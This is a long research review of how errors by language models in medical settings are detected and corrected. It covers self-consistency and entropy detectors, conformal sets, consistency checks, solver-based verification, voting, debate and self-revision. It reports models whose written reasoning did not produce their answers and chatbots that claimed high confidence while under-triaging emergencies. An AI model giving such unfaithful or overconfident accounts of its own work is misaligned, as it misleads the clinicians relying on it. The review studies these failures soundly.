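Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. This definition is approximate, since a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing on each draw would still appear in all 15 draws 46% of the time.

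In tests on science and trivia questions with models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repetition can therefore detect a smaller share of a larger model's errors, at least in these two families of models from 2024.

Tan and colleagues then compared four families of detector on each kind of error. The table shows the average AUROC over four models and two question sets:

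| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Correctness probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Correctness probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer in the test has an entropy of zero, a right answer can only tie with it or be rated more uncertain. The other three detectors do not depend on disagreement between answers, so their drop is more informative. The probe did best, but its average on self-consistent errors fell to 0.75 when it was trained on one question set and tested on the other.

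The last row adds a second model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the verifier's hidden state estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two probes' outputs. Larger verifiers helped more. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the score rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and to 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

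The researchers tried this because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those that Qwen2.5-14B made. The previous section reported much higher rates for agreement on a single multiple-choice answer, which is a less strict test.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 dose requests and gets 100 wrong, 40 of them with the same wrong dose every time. These numbers are invented to show what happens as the hospital lowers the threshold:

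| Refer to a pharmacist if entropy is above | Wrong doses referred | Wrong doses missed | Correct doses referred needlessly | Error rate among doses given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 1.0 | 25 | 75 | 20 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 90 | 6.4% |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 250 | 5.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 catches 15 more wrong doses and causes 160 more needless referrals. This is worthwhile if missing a wrong dose does more harm than about 11 needless referrals, which depends on the drug and how busy the pharmacist is. No threshold catches the 40 self-consistent errors, so the hospital could catch them only by referring every request or using another kind of check. AUROC doesn't show how many referrals a threshold causes or how many errors no threshold can catch.

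Phillips and colleagues found a similar lower limit on the error rate in practice. For each target error rate, they used one set of questions to find the threshold that let the model answer as many as possible within the target, then applied it to new questions. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could reach a 15% error rate only if the model answered very few questions. When the target was strict, the actual error rate stayed well above it. Adding the correctness probe brought the actual rate closer to the target.

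### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee about new cases by returning a set of answers instead of one. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose correct doses it knows. It asks the assistant about each patient ten times and scores the patient by the share of wrong answers. If seven answers were correct, the score is 0.3. The hospital then uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as a cut-off.

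For a new patient, the method scores each possible dose in the same way and keeps every dose that scores at or below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and the model's answers split 7, 2 and 1 across three doses. The doses then score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the first two are kept and the third is excluded.

The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct dose if the past and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 cases was equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off. This holds even if the model is inaccurate. But, like the limits established by testing, the guarantee may fail if the model or the mix of patients changes.

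The guarantee holds on average over all patients, so the sets could contain the correct dose for 95% of adults but only half of children on dialysis. Self-consistent errors also make the sets less useful. If the correct dose never appears among the ten answers, the patient's score is 1. If ten or more of the 99 past patients have that score, the cut-off becomes 1, and the set must include every possible dose to keep the guarantee.

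Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% coverage on questions from six common specialties, meaning that 90% of a model's answer sets would contain the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8%, with an average of 1.18 answers per set. OpenBioLLM reached 90.1% overall, but only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5% and missed the target in every specialty, which Testoni and Calixto attribute to overconfidence and to a calibration that did not carry over to the test questions. Its sets averaged only 1.08 answers, so a doctor would usually have seen a single answer with no indication of uncertainty.

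### After the system withholds an answer

These experiments show that repetition can detect many errors that vary from run to run. They don't show whether final decisions improve, because accuracy is measured only on the questions the system answers, without tracking what happens to the rest.

As a hypothetical example, suppose radiologists would answer 90% of Wienholt and colleagues' 706 questions correctly, whichever ones they received. If they accepted without checking the 334 GPT-4o answers that passed the filter, and answered the other 372 questions themselves, the combined accuracy would be about 84%, compared with 90% if they answered everything. They would save time on almost half of the questions, but there would be more errors. If they checked every answer, they could catch more errors but would save less time.

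Wienholt and colleagues say that radiologists should verify the answers before acting on them in safety-critical uses. They leave open whether frequent refusals would make the tool impractical, and whether doctors would rely too heavily on the answers that pass the filter. There is little research to draw on. Heydari and Alavi's review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), found 21 relevant sources, of which only five were empirical studies.

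A pharmacist who receives a referral also needs to know why the answers varied. If the assistant gave 400 mg six times and 1,000 mg four times, showing both doses and the reasoning behind each might help the pharmacist find the mistake. Showing only the more common dose could steer the pharmacist towards the wrong one. Taking the majority answer automatically would use the repeated answers to correct errors as well as detect them, and in this case it would usually choose the wrong dose.

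## Experiments on checking whether an answer agrees with itself and with rules

Repeated sampling misses errors that an assistant makes every time. Some of these errors conflict with other parts of the same answer, so software might find them by comparing the parts. For example, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on the case of a man with asthma who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. Physicians had classified the case as an emergency. The assistant noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly high, "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then reasoned that this didn't prove respiratory failure and advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

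In the *Nature Medicine* study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark from a friend or relative, and adding an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 variants once. It had to give an explanation, a confidence rating and one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

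Only four of the 60 descriptions were clear emergencies. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of its 64 responses to these four (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recommended less urgent care in none of 128 responses. The 51.6% rate therefore covers only two conditions and can't be applied to emergencies in general.

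### Checks that need no known right answer

In the asthma case, physicians had to decide the right answer before anyone could count the errors. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed tests that avoid this step. A tester finds questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

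The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, so an assistant that puts the chance of an emergency at 70% and the chance of no emergency at 50% has made an error, whatever is wrong with the patient. Adding a danger sign to a description must not lower the recommended urgency, and rewording the description without changing its meaning must not change the result.

ChatGPT Health failed checks of this kind when patients described suicidal thoughts. It showed some of these patients a banner linking to a crisis line. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without blood tests and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal blood tests don't make such thoughts less dangerous. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one, even though those with a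 method are at higher risk.

Ordering checks need care because added information can raise or lower the urgency of a case. The figures that Ramaswamy and colleagues report imply that ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of the 16 ketoacidosis variants that gave only symptoms, but 5 of the 16 that also included blood results confirming the condition. Those blood results also showed that the condition was mild, and in some explanations the assistant called other values reassuring. The physicians considered both versions emergencies, but a program could not determine whether urgency should rise or fall solely from the fact that blood results had been added.

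### Early experiments on chess and forecasting

Fluri and colleagues first tried their method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's score by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% (about 180) by more than 0.5. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

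A search designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. A system can therefore fail rarely on random cases and still have many failures that a more targeted search would find.

The researchers also found contradictions in language models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

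Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the work to ten checks and to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gives an event probability a and its denial probability b, the guaranteed profit is:

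−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. For probabilities of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the threshold at which the researchers counted a check as failed. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the result is 0.057 because the measure penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 100%. That suits medicine, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of a heart attack can change the treatment.

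Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. The researchers also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts until they agreed with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program had optimised for, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

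A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks, so passing a check is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Rewording the emergency cases

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one variant of each of Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency were unchanged. The models answered either with a letter for the level of urgency or in free text, which two language models then converted to a letter.

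| Wording | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |

When the models answered with a letter, rewording changed the emergency rate only slightly. Changing the form of the answer had a much larger effect on the four emergency cases but barely changed the average over all 60.

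Part of that effect comes from the scoring. With the patient's wording, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage still recommended being seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high. The scale had no level between the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours, so this answer counted as the less urgent of the two. Any program that compares written advice has the same problem, because it must first reduce a conditional plan to a category.

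The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that asthma patients like these had to go to the emergency department. Calculating an under-triage rate requires settling that dispute, but checking consistency does not.

### Checking a dose against its own premises

Numbers are easier to compare than advice. Suppose an assistant writes that a patient weighs 70 kg, that the drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and that the patient should therefore receive 1,500 mg. A short program can extract the three numbers and multiply 70 by 15 to get 1,050 mg. The recommended dose is therefore 43% higher than the answer's own figures imply.

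The program can't determine which number is wrong. If the patient weighs 100 kg, the dose is right and the assistant misquoted the weight. Automatically replacing 1,500 mg with 1,050 mg could then cause an underdose, so it would be safer to withhold the answer and ask someone to check the patient's record.

The program also needs a tolerance, because pharmacists round doses to amounts they can measure. With a tolerance of 10%, it would accept any dose from 945 to 1,155 mg.

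### Translating rules into logic

Hospital protocols contain conditions and exceptions as well as multiplication. To check an answer against them, researchers translate both the protocol and the answer into logical statements and pass them to a solver. This program looks for values that make all the statements true, or proves that none exist. In the dose example, the statements are that the weight is 70, the rate is 15, the dose equals the weight times the rate, and the dose is 1,500. No values satisfy all four, so the solver reports a contradiction.

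Amazon sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model translates a policy document into rules, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the service goes ahead only if all three translations support the same claim.

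The solver then searches for situations that the rules allow. If the premises can't be true under the rules, it reports the claim as impossible. This test has to come first because any conclusion follows logically from contradictory statements, so the service would otherwise approve every claim with contradictory premises. If the premises can be true, the claim is valid when the conclusion must then be true, and invalid when the conclusion must then be false.

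In the remaining case, the conclusion may be true or false depending on facts the answer leaves out. For example, "The rate is 15 mg per kilogram, so give 1,050 mg" is right only for a patient who weighs 70 kg. The service does not approve such answers, but it returns one situation in which the conclusion holds and one in which it fails.

An and colleagues show the value of this with an invented park that offers discounts and prepaid credit. A chatbot tells a pensioner that $35.40 is not enough for a ticket. The solver finds that it is enough if the pensioner first buys 15 credits for $9, which brings the total to $35.34. The researchers asked two Claude models to judge the chatbot's answer, and both accepted it.

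### Amazon's test results

The researchers tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, each three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. No one had corrected the rules by hand. The last two columns follow from the published counts:

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Answers approved | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three matching translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 (5.6%) |
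| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 (7.8%) |
| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 98.2% | 32.4% | 396 | 30 (7.6%) |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based method | 99.9% | 6.6% | 76 | 1 (1.3%) |

"Soundness" here is the share of all decisions, including rejections, that are not wrong approvals. A service that rejected everything would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the share of correct answers that were approved. They chose this definition of soundness because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any request is to end in a wrong approval.

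About 1 in 18 approved answers in this test were wrong, and this is the rate a nurse with an approved answer needs to know. By that measure, the service was only slightly better than three language models acting as judges, which approved more than twice as many correct answers. The soundness figure also depends on the mix of answers, two-thirds of which were correct. If every answer had been wrong and the service had approved the same share of wrong answers, its soundness would have been 98.2%.

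Most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells the service, and their test set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. An earlier version of the paper (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results, with 99.2% soundness and 15.6% of correct answers approved. The researchers produced most of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no, and say real chatbot errors may differ.

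### What passes these checks

An answer can pass every check and still be wrong if its premises are false but agree with one another. Suppose the patient in the dose example weighs 50 kg but the weight is recorded as 70 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, a recommendation of 1,050 mg passes, although the right dose is 750 mg. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to check whether the diagnoses in an AI-written radiology report follow from the findings in the same report. This catches diagnoses that the findings don't support. But if the model misses a fracture on the scan, the findings and diagnosis can both omit it and still agree.

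The rules may also be wrong. An and colleagues describe an airline policy that refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later makes exceptions, including for passengers denied boarding. The language model translated both statements as absolute rules, so when an answer correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could have a refund, the service labelled it impossible. The same mistake could make the service approve a wrong answer. If the translated answer didn't mention the denied boarding, the rules would support refusing the refund.

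Correcting that policy by hand took several hours. On a test of 62 answers, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. However, about two-thirds of the test cases had been used in making the corrections. Only 18 of the answers should have been rejected, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%.

Even with correct rules, the solver can give a wrong result if the answer is translated incorrectly. If "up to 15 mg per kilogram" becomes "15 mg per kilogram", for example, the solver's logic may be valid, but it will be checking the wrong instruction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that 96.1% of translations into a formal language for planning problems were grammatically correct, but only 24.8 to 34.2% had the right meaning. For a logic that describes the order of events, over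 90% were grammatical and 44.4 to 86.1% had the right meaning, depending on how the system handled ambiguous wording.

In Amazon's test, comparing three translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals by almost half. The comparison can't catch a mistake that all three translators make. Testers who look only at verdicts can also miss translation errors. *LEANGUARD* (2026), in reviewing earlier work, notes that an incorrect translation can still lead to the expected verdict.

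### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to a model's written reasoning by translating each step into logic, partly because a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. But a model may also write valid reasoning that didn't lead to its answer.

An explanation written after the answer can't have produced that answer. Even when the explanation comes first, something in the patient's message can influence the recommendation without appearing in the written steps. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the message included a friend's or relative's misleading reassurance or alarm, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. An explanation that mentioned only the symptoms would omit this influence.

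Researchers can test for this by removing the remark and asking again. They can also alter a step in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same when a supposedly decisive step changes, the model probably did not depend on that step.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a related gap between what models write and what they choose. They gave five models another asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time in free text, but only 4 times when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it every time in free text and never when choosing a letter, while two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. The researchers also cite a study of small open models in which internal signals for medical concepts were active while the models read the case but inactive when they produced the letter.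 This is consistent with the letter depending on something other than the medical reasoning, but doesn't prove it, because the information could have reached that point in another form.

It's unclear how often models recognise a danger and then advise waiting. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 identified all the warning signs in 44 of 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems and under-triaged 4. Grok 4.1 identified them all in 34 and under-triaged 11. For both models, all the under-triaged responses may have been among those that missed a warning sign, so these totals don't show whether the problem in the ChatGPT Health test recurred.

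Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency.

A hospital can check the recommendation against the patient's record instead of relying on the explanation. For asthma, a program could reject any advice to wait when the patient's carbon dioxide is above a set level. Physicians would first have to agree on that level, and they already disagree about which of these patients need emergency care.

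## Experiments on correcting errors by voting, debate and revision

After finding a contradiction or disagreement, a system still needs to look for the right answer. It can do so without calling a person by asking a model several times and taking the most common answer (voting), by letting several copies of a model read and respond to one another's answers before they vote (debate), or by asking one model to reconsider its own answer (self-revision). Voting can only select an answer that some run has already given. Debate and self-revision can produce a new one, but they can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

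### Voting over repeated answers

In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, in which a model works through a question several times with random sampling and a program takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The method relies on mistakes producing many different answers while sound reasoning usually leads to the same one. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

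The two-out-of-three formula requires each version to be right more than half the time, but voting can work below that threshold when wrong answers differ. Suppose an assistant gives the right dose on 40% of runs and three wrong doses on 20% each. With enough runs, the right dose will almost always get the most votes. Choi, Zhu and Li prove this in *Debate or Vote* (2025) for any question whose right answer is the single most likely one. Their simplest guarantee requires more than K/Δ² runs, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the gap in probability between the two most likely. That is more than 100 runs in this example, though votes with fewer runs can also help.

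Voting increases the error rate when the most likely answer is wrong, as with the dose assistant in the opening example. A vote over 25 runs would select its wrong dose about 85% of the time.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making the results worse for some patients. Suppose an assistant recommends the right dose on 80% of runs for most patients, but on only 40% of runs for the fifth of patients whose cases are difficult. For each difficult case, the other runs nearly always give the same wrong dose. A single run is right 72% of the time overall. A vote over very many runs raises this to 80%, but every patient with a difficult case then gets the wrong dose, while all the others get the right one.

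In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested voting over repeated answers on 20 models from 2023 to early 2025, using multiple-choice questions about safety-related law in mainland China and Hong Kong. Voting raised the average accuracy of 18 models. Vicuna-13B, which had scored only 30% on single answers, dropped by 0.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed because its answers rarely varied.

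Voting still left errors uncorrected in the same tests. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right option at least once in five attempts on 87.9% of questions, but its accuracy with voting was 76.6%. Some of those right options were probably lucky guesses, but a check that could recognise right answers could have scored higher than voting did.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), a vote of nine answers also raised the average accuracy of 23 small, openly available models by 3 to 8 percentage points on three of four tasks. It made little difference on the fourth, simple arithmetic, where the models already scored 91%.

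Voting can also fail because the sampled answers are worse than the single answer they replace. Hu and colleagues tested Ministral 3 8B on GSM8K, comparing one answer at temperature 0 with a vote of three at temperature 0.7. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 74.7% with voting, which got 27 problems wrong that the single answer had got right and corrected only 3. Hu and colleagues suspect that the temperature was too high for arithmetic. Each of the three answers also had only a third of the single answer's length limit, which might explain why some contained no usable result.

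### A million steps without an error

Voting works best on small steps with one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on a long series of such steps, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models had previously solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

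The researchers' system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. Each call supplies the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for finding the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model must move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returns the move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call.

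MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, then queries the model again. In tests, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In the long replies, the model had often made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. MAKER discards badly formatted replies instead of repairing them because the researchers found that formatting errors often came with faulty reasoning.

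The remaining replies count as votes. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than its mirror image, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore:

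1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 99, so each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. Over exactly one million steps, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step is wrong | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 36% |
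| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, a step needs only about 4.1 votes on average, and a task a hundred times longer would need a lead only about one vote larger. These figures depend on giving each call a single step. If a call had to produce many moves, two replies would rarely match in full, and the researchers calculate that the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

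The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, with k = 3. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error, and the system completed the whole puzzle without one.

The table assumes that votes on the same step are independent and that every step is equally hard. If one step in the million had p = 0.4, the chance of finishing without an error at k = 4 would fall from 99% to about 16%. The experiment came close to such a case. Most steps needed about three votes, but one needed 18. MAKER listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in sample replies to that step the model read one list from the wrong end and chose an illegal move. Two of these replies made the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so their votes went to two different wrong answers instead of adding up against the right one.

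Errors also recurred on other steps. When the researchers accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess.

The puzzle suits this method well. The prompt contains a correct procedure, so the model only has to carry it out, and it needs only the current position and previous move to do so. Each step has one right answer, which a program can compare exactly. The steps are also similar in difficulty, and the researchers could measure p in advance because they knew every right move. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test whether language models can carry out long tasks.

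Most medical decisions lack these advantages. If the procedure in the prompt were wrong, or the starting position recorded incorrectly, every vote would share the mistake. The researchers also tested a version that had to divide a problem into steps itself. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and succeeded on about 95% of six-digit pairs. They describe these results as preliminary, and multiplication, too, has a known procedure.

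### Debate compared with voting

In the usual form of debate, several copies of a model answer separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may change its own. After a few rounds, a program takes a majority vote. Debate often does better than a single answer, but it also uses many more calls, so the fair comparison is with a vote among separate answers, without debate, that uses the same number of calls.

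Choi and colleagues compared voting, using one answer from each of five copies of a model, with debate that continued for two, three or five more rounds. Voting did better on average over seven sets of questions, even though it used fewer answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and voting 76.9%. On professional medicine questions, most forms of debate did slightly better than voting for Qwen, but all did worse for Llama 3.1 8B.

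They explain the result with a model of how the copies influence one another. Each copy starts with a tally of support for each possible answer and adds the answers it reads to that tally. If the copies give the right answer 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the answers each one reads are right, and its expected support for the right answer stays at 60%. Debate can move a particular group towards or away from the right answer, but it doesn't improve the average. The model assumes that copies count answers without judging the arguments behind them. Copies that could recognise the better argument would do better than it predicts, but in the experiments the copies' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

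Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers exactly. Three copies debated for three rounds, which produced nine answers, and the control was a vote of nine separate answers. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models, with 100 questions per task:

| Task | One answer | Vote of nine | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
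| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |

Only the difference in the last row is larger than chance would easily explain. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy had to read the others' answers. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate still scored 1.04 points lower than a vote of nine answers from the same models.

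Debate did correct some errors. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from their first round, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Giving the copies different characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, reduced accuracy. More ordinary roles, such as mathematician or doctor, had mixed effects when Choi and colleagues gave them to copies of Qwen2.5-7B. After two rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others' answers, accuracy was lower with roles than without them on school maths problems (80.3% against 88.7%) but higher on professional medicine (84.2% against 80.5%).

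Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may affect other experiments. Long debates can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, and software may cut them off without warning. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting until the researchers corrected this, after which the two were about equal.

Hu and colleagues instead limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. They tested two small models on two sets of questions, and debate was best in only one of the four combinations. It helped most when three sampled answers all differed, which left voting without a majority. On 74 such questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% with voting and 35% with debate. Even 35% is far too low for a safety-critical decision, so a system that produces three different answers would do better to refer the decision to a person.

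*MADIAVE* (2025) reports that debate outperformed voting when GPT-4o was used to infer product attributes that descriptions did not state directly. With ten calls for each method, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%. But other ways of arranging ten calls of debate scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so the advantage depended on the arrangement.

Debate can also remove disagreement that would have warned of an error. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which debates often settled on the majority opinion even when it was a common misconception. Copies may agree only because they have read one another's answers, so a hospital that uses disagreement to trigger a referral should record it before the copies exchange answers.

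### Asking a model to revise its answer

Self-revision needs only one model and a second request, such as "check your answer and correct any mistakes". If a model is right with probability a, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and changes a share b of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)f − ab. The more accurate the model is, the larger f must be relative to b for revision to help. For a model that is right 90% of the time, f must be more than nine times b.

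In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when they had no outside information. Some earlier successes depended on telling the model whether its first answer was right, which a real user could not do.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the test with five newer models. One task was to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is easy. The researchers also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The last two columns give shares of all questions:

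| Model and task | Before revision | After revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical conditions | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logical conditions | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
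| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the logical conditions, Haiku corrected about three-quarters of its errors and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On the expert questions, it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, though many of those right answers had probably been guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points on the expert questions, but almost 20% of its answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A doctor who asked it to reconsider would often get a different recommendation and have little reason to prefer it to the first.

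Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the BBEH problem types for how easily a solver could check an answer. Revision helped more on types rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). The researchers did not compare revision with a vote that used the same amount of compute, so their results don't show that revision is the better use of a second call.

The wording of the request can also lead a model to change its answer. Hu and colleagues took 127 questions to which Llama 3.1 8B had given the same answer three times. They asked the model for a reason its answer might be wrong, then whether to keep or change it. It chose to change all 127 answers, although about half had been right. They caution that the prompt may have pushed the model to change its answers.

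### What outside feedback adds

When a model reviews its own answer, it uses the same knowledge that produced any errors in it. A calculator, a database or a test that runs a program can supply information the model lacked, and can also show that an answer is already right and doesn't need changing.

Choi and colleagues estimated the value of that protection with an artificial version of debate, in which the program stopped any copy that gave the right answer from changing it. On formal logic questions, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. A real system could do this only if it already had the answers, but on tasks with a reliable test, the test can play a similar role.

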